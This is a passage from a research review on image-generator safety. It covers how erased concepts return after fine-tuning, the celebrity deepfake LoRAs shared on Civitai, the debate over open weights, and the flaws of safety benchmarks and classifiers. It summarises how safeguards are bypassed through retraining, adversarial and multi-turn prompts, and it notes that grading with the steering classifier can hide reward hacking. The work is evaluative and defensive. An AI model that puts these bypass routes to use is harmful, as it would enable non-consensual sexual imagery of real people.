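Freezing part of the network clearly helped, but the choice of heads seems to matter much less for durability than the theory implies. With no heads frozen, fine-tuning raised the basic rate from 0% to 34%. Freezing 30 random heads held it to 4%, as did freezing the 30 *least* stable ones. SHACE did better than both under the adversarial search, but most of that advantage existed before the fine-tuning.

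Kim's team keeps the safety training in a separate LoRA, which the developer detaches before fine-tuning the model and reattaches afterward. With ESD, this held the average rate of exposed body parts to 6.1%, compared with 17.1% when the safety LoRA stayed attached during fine-tuning. Alam and colleagues instead repeated the original safety procedure after fine-tuning. This recovered 86% of the original safety level for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for Forget-Me-Not, though they call the result preliminary.

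Both repairs suit a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but they can't stop a user who has the weights from leaving the LoRA off or skipping the repair.

ResAlign and SHACE stay in the weights, but deliberate retraining on harmful images is a much harder test than retraining on dog pictures. Earlier studies cited by Boheng Li's team found that very brief training on harmful images largely restored what erasure had removed. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) presents an attack that reversed leading erasure methods and a defence that resists it better. Despite the title, better resistance to one attack doesn't show that erasure is irreversible. Jun Li and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method of this kind, including SHACE, offers a general guarantee against retraining on the erased concept itself.

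### Models made to depict real people

People who want a model that can depict a particular person often don't need to train one, because others share ready-made models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted these on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, using the public records of every model its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". The tag is used almost entirely for realistic depictions of identifiable people. By December 2024, there were 34,439 such models, with 14.9 million downloads. About 80% were LoRAs, which someone can make from a few photographs on a consumer computer.

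They then labelled by hand 15,349 Stable Diffusion and FLUX variants on Civitai and on Hugging Face, a larger site for AI models of all kinds. About 2,080 were made to depict identifiable people, 96% of them women. Fewer than 200 of these variants were on Hugging Face, and the rest were on Civitai.

Not all the subjects were famous, and one person tagged as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Uploading was concentrated, as abuse on Grok was. One account uploaded 975 of the models, while half of the 2,804 uploaders shared only one each.

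It is unclear how many of the celebrity models were meant for sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw". The true share is probably higher, because the site banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. Hawkins and colleagues chose for ethical reasons not to generate any images, so they couldn't check what the models produce. Download counts don't show how many pictures people made, and the count of models leaves out those that people kept private.

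Hugging Face's rules already prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents, so the models there probably broke them. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people on its site, but not models capable of making such pictures, so an uploader could advertise one of these models with innocent examples. In May 2025, Civitai banned content that depicts real people, including models made for that purpose. The ban makes such models harder to find, but it doesn't remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

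Enforcement can work when a site takes it seriously. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai made for realistic depictions of children, which the site had long prohibited. Civitai also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. The researchers suggest that sites require evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person and ban the small group of people who upload the most.

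### Should developers release the weights?

Much of the evidence in this field exists because some developers released their model weights. Researchers had to retrain the models and look inside them to show that erased concepts return. Outsiders can't do this with ChatGPT Images 2.5 and have to rely largely on what OpenAI publishes.

Open weights also have benefits that access through a company's servers can't fully replace. A hospital can train a model on its own scans without sending them to anyone, and a small firm can build a product without depending on a larger competitor's prices and rules. Supervised access for researchers could preserve some of the scientific benefit, but not this privacy or independence.

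The main argument against release is that nobody can reverse it. A company that finds a weakness in its service can fix it the same day and suspend the people who exploited it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people who want the old one will keep it. Release can also harm people who had no part in the decision, such as a woman whose photographs someone used to train a LoRA. But keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee restraint, since xAI controlled Grok throughout the scandal.

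Data from Civitai suggest that a better base model can make abuse easier even when older ones are freely available. Uploads of celebrity models to the site jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released FLUX, and by December, 44% of new FLUX LoRAs there depicted identifiable people. The timing doesn't prove that FLUX caused the rise, but it gives some reason to doubt the argument that another open model adds little risk because capable ones already exist.

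Black Forest Labs says that before releasing FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], an open-weight editing model from 2025, it filtered the training data, trained the model further to resist abusive requests, and had outsiders test it. Stability AI also filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. Such measures protect people who use a model as released and make abuse more work, but the fine-tuning results give little reason to expect them to stop someone determined.

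That difference will matter to developers under the new EU ban, which covers general-purpose systems only for what they can produce without significant technical modification. A model that makes intimate images of real people only after retraining might fall outside the ban, depending on whether regulators count adding a small, ready-made LoRA as a significant modification.

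## How is safety measured, and what do the measurements miss?

Regulators who enforce the EU ban will have to judge how well a generator's safeguards work. Most published evidence comes from one kind of test, in which researchers run a fixed set of risky prompts through a model and use a classifier to count the harmful images. They then run harmless prompts to check whether ordinary images have got worse.

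### The standard test

The best-known set of risky prompts is I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts". Schramowski, Brack and colleagues published it in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), along with the steering method of that name. They searched Lexica, a public collection of Stable Diffusion images and prompts, for seven kinds of content, including hate, violence and sexual images, and kept 4,703 prompts. Lexica's search compares the query with the images, so many of the prompts themselves look innocent, and a text classifier rated only 1.5% as toxic.

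Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated ten images per prompt. An image counted as inappropriate if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it, and 39% of the images met that criterion.

NudeNet detects exposed body parts and gives each one a confidence score. The researcher decides which parts count as unsafe and how high the score must be to flag an image. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains that Q16 converts the image to a CLIP embedding and finds the closest match among a few stored embeddings, some of which represent unsafe content. NudeNet can't recognise violence, and Q16 gives no reason for the label it assigns. Neither can determine whether the person in a picture is real or agreed to appear in it.

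For ordinary quality, most papers report FID and CLIPScore. FID (Fréchet inception distance) uses a separate network to turn each picture into a list of features. It then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features in generated pictures ($g$) and real ones ($r$):

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_g-\mu_r\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID means the two collections look more alike. FID doesn't use the prompts, so if a model drew every picture for the wrong prompt, the score would stay the same. CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the prompt and the picture, usually multiplied by 100. But it reduces the whole prompt to one number, so a picture with two vases instead of three may score almost as well as the correct one.

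### How classifier errors distort the count

Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are harmful. A classifier catches 80% of these, which is 40, and wrongly flags 3% of the other 950, which is 28.5 on average. It reports 68.5 harmful images, not 50. In general, if the true rate is $p$, the classifier catches a share $s$ of harmful images and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the reported rate is

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

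The errors also distort comparisons. If a new safeguard halves the number of harmful images to 25, the classifier flags about 49, so a 50% reduction looks like a 28% reduction. If the safeguard removes all the harmful images, the classifier still flags 30.

With $s$ and $f$, one can calculate the true rate from the measured one, but both values depend on the images being classified. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of landscapes may do so for far more beach photographs. *ASCG* (2026) shows NudeNet marking swimwear and sports clothes as unsafe, so scoring models with it rewards developers for suppressing harmless pictures.

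This problem affected I2P from the start. The classifiers flagged 9% of the images generated with Safe Latent Diffusion's strongest setting, and Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the classifiers' false-positive rate was about the same, so nearly all the remaining flags could have been mistakes. A later method that scored 7% on the same test wouldn't clearly be safer.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with human labels on 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's safety checker agreed with people on 59.0% of the images, a classifier from the Unsafe Diffusion project on 73.5%, and OpenAI's moderation model on 89.2%. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found the opposite problem to *ASCG*, with a nudity detector missing 12% to 25% of what it should have found across the paper's three test sets, while false detections stayed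 below 1%.

The measured share of unsafe images can depend heavily on the classifier. In one experiment from *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), NudeNet flagged 51% of images as unsafe, Q16 flagged 12% and Stable Diffusion's filter flagged 1.5%.

Two teams that use NudeNet may still count different things. Schramowski's team counted only exposed genitalia. *SHIFT* (2026) counts nine kinds of exposed body part, including feet, armpits and bellies, so a picture of someone barefoot can count as inappropriate.

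### Ruined pictures that pass as safe

A safeguard can also score well on safety by ruining the image, as some of the erasure results showed. Quality checks usually miss this damage because researchers run them on harmless prompts.

To detect this, Kil and colleagues used a vision-language model as a judge. It labels each picture as safe, a partial violation, a full violation or not relevant. The last label covers both ruined pictures and clear pictures of something else. On one set of adversarial prompts, NudeNet flagged only 8.9% of the pictures from a model edited with RECE. The judge labelled none of the pictures as full violations, but it labelled 45.6% as not relevant.

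The contrast was even sharper for the self-harm prompts in I2P. Q16 flagged 13.3% of the images from Safe Latent Diffusion's strongest setting, the lowest rate of any method. But the judge rated only 5.0% of that setting's images safe or partial, the two acceptable categories, which was the worst result in the comparison.

The judge also makes mistakes. Kil's team compared its labels with the majority vote of human volunteers on 328 images. The judge found 32 of the 34 full violations but applied that label to 85 images in total, so most of those labels were wrong. With the safe and partial labels merged, the judge agreed with the volunteers on 93% of sexual images but only 70% of harassment images. Such a judge is useful for finding ruined images, but its violation rates need correcting as much as NudeNet's do.

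### The hidden loss of ordinary ability

FID and CLIPScore can also miss damage that safety methods do to images for harmless prompts. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) retested eight safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with TIFA. In TIFA, a vision-language model answers questions about a picture, and the score is the share of answers that match the prompt. For a prompt about two red cups on a table, the questions might cover the number, colour and position of the cups, so a picture of three red cups on a table would score two out of three.

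The table shows some of the results. The last column is the average attack success rate on five sets of prompts, measured with NudeNet. SAGE is the team's own remedy and is unrelated to the SAGE stage of InGuard.

| Method | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore | TIFA | Counts | Attributes | Spatial relations | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 17.2 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 63.6 | 79.6 | 52.9 | 67.6% |
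| RECE | 17.5 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 61.1 | 77.6 | 50.9 | 18.1% |
| DES | 16.2 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 59.3 | 77.4 | 51.7 | 1.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.7 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 44.5 | 68.0 | 41.9 | 0.4% |
| MACE | 24.9 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 55.5 | 69.6 | 47.4 | 7.4% |
| SAGE | 15.9 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 61.1 | 80.1 | 53.8 | 1.2% |

DES, a method that retrains the text encoder, is the clearest case of a misleading FID score. Its FID was better than the original model's, but its TIFA score, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell by 4.7 points overall and by 13 on questions about food. On GenEval, MACE's accuracy at drawing two requested objects together dropped from 34.9% to 8.8%.

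CLIPScore did better than the paper's title suggests, ranking the methods in almost exactly the same order as TIFA. Its scale misleads readers, because a fall from 26.5 to 23.9 looks minor but accompanied a 13-point fall in TIFA. FID was the measure that pointed in the wrong direction for DES.

Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage to the text encoder. Safety training pulls the embeddings of harmless prompts closer together, which makes it harder for the generator to tell them apart. They measure the spread of $B$ prompts as the average squared distance from their mean:

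$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2$$

The spread fell to 80% of its original value after DES and to 72% after AdvUnlearn. Training also changed which prompts were nearest neighbours. SAGE adds two penalties to DES. One applies whenever the spread falls below the original encoder's, and the other preserves the similarities between each prompt and its nearest neighbours.

SAGE recovered most of the lost ability with little loss of safety, which supports the explanation for methods that retrain the text encoder. The explanation can't account for MACE, which edits the denoising network and still had one of the largest falls in ability. The main results also come from a generator released in 2022.

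### Counting more kinds of harm

Tests built around nudity and gore leave out many other harms. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers toxicity, privacy and fairness with 2,669 prompts. The toxicity prompts include humiliation and illegal activity, and the privacy prompts include public figures and identity documents.

Newer models weren't reliably safer. On the toxicity prompts, 82.6% of SDXL's pictures were safe, compared with 60.0% for the later Stable Diffusion 3. On the privacy prompts, the figures were 67.2% and 34.0%. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, MACE raised the share of safe pictures on the toxicity prompts from 52.7% to 79.9%, while ESD raised it to 64.2%.

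For fairness, the benchmark uses neutral descriptions of people and measures how unevenly the pictures represent $n$ groups:

$$D = 1 - \frac{H(P)}{\log n}$$

$H(P)$ is the entropy of the groups' shares. A model that shows equal numbers of men and women scores 0, one that shows only men scores 1, and one that shows 90% men scores 0.53. Most models did worst on race, with scores from 0.20 for Stable Diffusion 3 to 0.83 for PixArt-α. The measure treats equal shares as fair, but another possible standard is to match the population of a particular country.

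Pictures can also contain offensive writing. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ToxicBench benchmark and tested five generators, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. All five wrote slurs and sexual insults into pictures when prompted. Two detectors built for visual content caught 6% to 46% of these pictures, depending on the detector and the generator.

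Reading the text in the generated images and passing it to a toxicity classifier caught 50% to 91% of cases. The method worked best on FLUX, which spells well. Misspelled slurs often got past the classifier even though people could recognise them. SDXL's lower detection rate may be partly due to text that nobody could read.

Existing defences damaged harmless words almost as much as offensive ones. Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) therefore retrain only the layers that produce text, using pairs of images that differ in one word.

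*FVH-Bench* (October 2026) tests for "functional visual harm", meaning harm that a picture makes possible even if nothing in it is shocking. Examples include forged records, imitation app screens and posters with dangerous medical advice. Zhu, Liu and colleagues sent 669 such requests to 11 recent generators.

The generators refused 2.45% of the requests on average. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%, but its pictures also carried out the harmful requests most fully, scoring an average of 4.93 out of 5. Wan 2.7 Image refused only 0.45% but scored 3.68. A model that renders text clearly and lays out documents well makes better forgeries, so better image quality raises this kind of risk unless safeguards also improve.

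Five dedicated safety detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful pictures. GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% with a general safety policy and 90.8% when it checked separate conditions for each harmful function. The second figure may be optimistic, because Zhu and colleagues designed those conditions around the same five functions that define the benchmark. Three AI judges scored the harm, but their scores closely matched human ratings on 300 pictures.

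OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT Images found low failure rates, but they used different prompts and a different definition of a violation, so they don't contradict these results. A company's safety rate also covers only the harms it chose to count.

### Editing and several turns

Photo editing, which caused the Grok scandal, now has its own benchmarks. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines 660 images with nine general editing instructions, for a total of 5,940 requests. Safe and unsafe images come with the same instructions, so any difference in refusals must come from the image. The table shows how often two commercial systems refused.

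| Request | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless edit of a safe image | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Harmless edit of an unsafe image | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Hiding sensitive content in an unsafe image | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Harmful edit of a safe image | 86.9% | 81.5% |
| Harmful edit of an unsafe image | 87.3% | 81.7% |

Both systems reacted mainly to the words of the request. They allowed most harmless edits of unsafe images, such as improving picture quality, but refused a fifth of the requests to make such images less harmful. Alibaba's downloadable Qwen editing model refused nothing.

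The benchmark records only whether a system returned a picture, so some of the allowed edits may have been harmless. Its definition of an unsafe image also comes from content moderation. An ordinary photograph of a clothed stranger counts as safe, and no instruction depends on whether the person agreed to the edit. A system could do well on this test and still fail to protect someone whose photograph a classmate uploads.

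*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) holds the harmful result constant and varies how the user asks for it. The same forbidden picture might come from a text prompt, an edit of one image, a combination of two images or a series of edits. The table gives the attack success rate for four of the 15 models.

| Model | Text prompt | One edit | Combining images | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
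| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | – | 53.9% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% |

For GPT-5, every route with an image was riskier than text alone. The reverse was true for OmniGen2, but it probably isn't safer over several turns. A weak model may fail at a harmful task because it loses track of what the user wants, and an attack success rate doesn't distinguish this failure from a refusal. Lee and colleagues propose a separate score for whether a model recognises that its own output is unsafe.

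### Why results from different papers don't compare

Many safety papers still test Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, and I2P's prompts came from users of those early models. *InGuard* found that I2P's sexual prompts produced pornographic pictures only 3% to 16% of the time on five current open-weight generators without filters. *InGuard*'s own newer prompts did so 30% to 77% of the time. A company could therefore report a low I2P score for a model with no effective safeguards.

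Scores vary between papers even for an unmodified model. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a CLIPScore of 26.5 in Yousaf's tests and 31.0 in the T2I-RiskyPrompt paper by Zhang and colleagues. Kil's team calculates FID against images from the original model instead of real photographs, so its values are much lower than other teams'. Scores are therefore mainly useful for comparisons within the same table.

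Results also depend on how many images are generated per prompt and how they are counted. Schramowski's team reported the share of all images that the classifiers flagged. Zhang and colleagues generated two images per prompt and counted the prompt if either was risky. If each image has an independent 30% chance of being harmful, the first method gives 30% and the second gives 51%, or 97% with ten images per prompt.

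Testing on a fixed list of prompts also reveals little about how a safeguard handles people who change their prompts after a refusal. In Yousaf's tests, RECE let through 6.0% of I2P's sexual prompts but 36.1% of another set optimised to get past safeguards. Safe Latent Diffusion let through 20.8% on I2P and 98.1% on the hardest set. Even those harder prompts were fixed in advance, so a search aimed at a particular safeguard could succeed more often.

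Another problem is that grading a model with the same classifier used to train it can't reveal reward hacking. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) used NudeNet both to steer the generator and to evaluate it. The paper acknowledged the possible bias and repeated the evaluation with a second classifier, and the method kept its advantage. It also found that GPT-4o and Q16 violence scores had a correlation of 0.94 across models and settings. Classifiers can therefore agree on which method is safer even when they disagree about individual pictures, though Kil's self-harm results show that they don't always.

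*UniSAFE* has a milder version of the same problem. Its three AI judges come from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families, and it also tests models from those families. Averaging the judges' scores reduces the risk of favouritism, and the scores had a 0.96 correlation with human ratings.

### Who decides what is harmful?

People disagree about some harms much more than others. Kharlapenko and colleagues had members of their own team label about 1,300 generated pictures. Agreement was moderate for nudity, with a kappa of 0.46 to 0.57, but only 0.24 for hate. No classifier can match everyone's judgement when people disagree this much, and people outside a single research team may disagree even more.

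Companies also disagree about what to allow. In Yang's benchmark, GPT allowed 70.4% of the edits to unsafe political images, while Gemini allowed 34.8%. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that their seven categories are incomplete and that what counts as inappropriate varies between cultures and over time. A bare shoulder or a political caricature may be ordinary in one country and forbidden in another. A benchmark that combines such cases with sexual images of real people uses one score for two very different problems.

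Averages can also hide which groups are harmed most. Schramowski's team gave Stable Diffusion short, ambiguous prompts that each named one of 50 countries. On average, 35% of the pictures showed nudity, but for Japan the figure was over 75%.

### What nobody may test directly

The standard test isn't available for child sexual abuse material. To count how often a model produces it, a tester would have to create it, which is a crime in many countries whatever the purpose.

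Some governments are opening limited legal routes to testing. Under the EU's new ban, national law determines whether a developer may run such tests. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised AI developers and child-safety organisations test whether models can produce such images. Such permission would let only a few organisations measure this directly, and outsiders would have to trust the results because they couldn't repeat the tests.

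Researchers who can't test for forbidden images directly need stand-ins, such as the child wearing glasses in Creţu's tests of data filtering. If a model can still draw the stand-in, the filter hasn't stopped it from combining a filtered concept with an unfiltered one. Failure to draw it is weaker evidence of safety, because the forbidden combination may be easier to produce than the harmless one. Neither result measures how often the model would produce the forbidden images.

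A developer can also test a prompt filter without generating any images. This shows how often the filter recognises an unsafe request, but not what the model would produce if the filter missed one.
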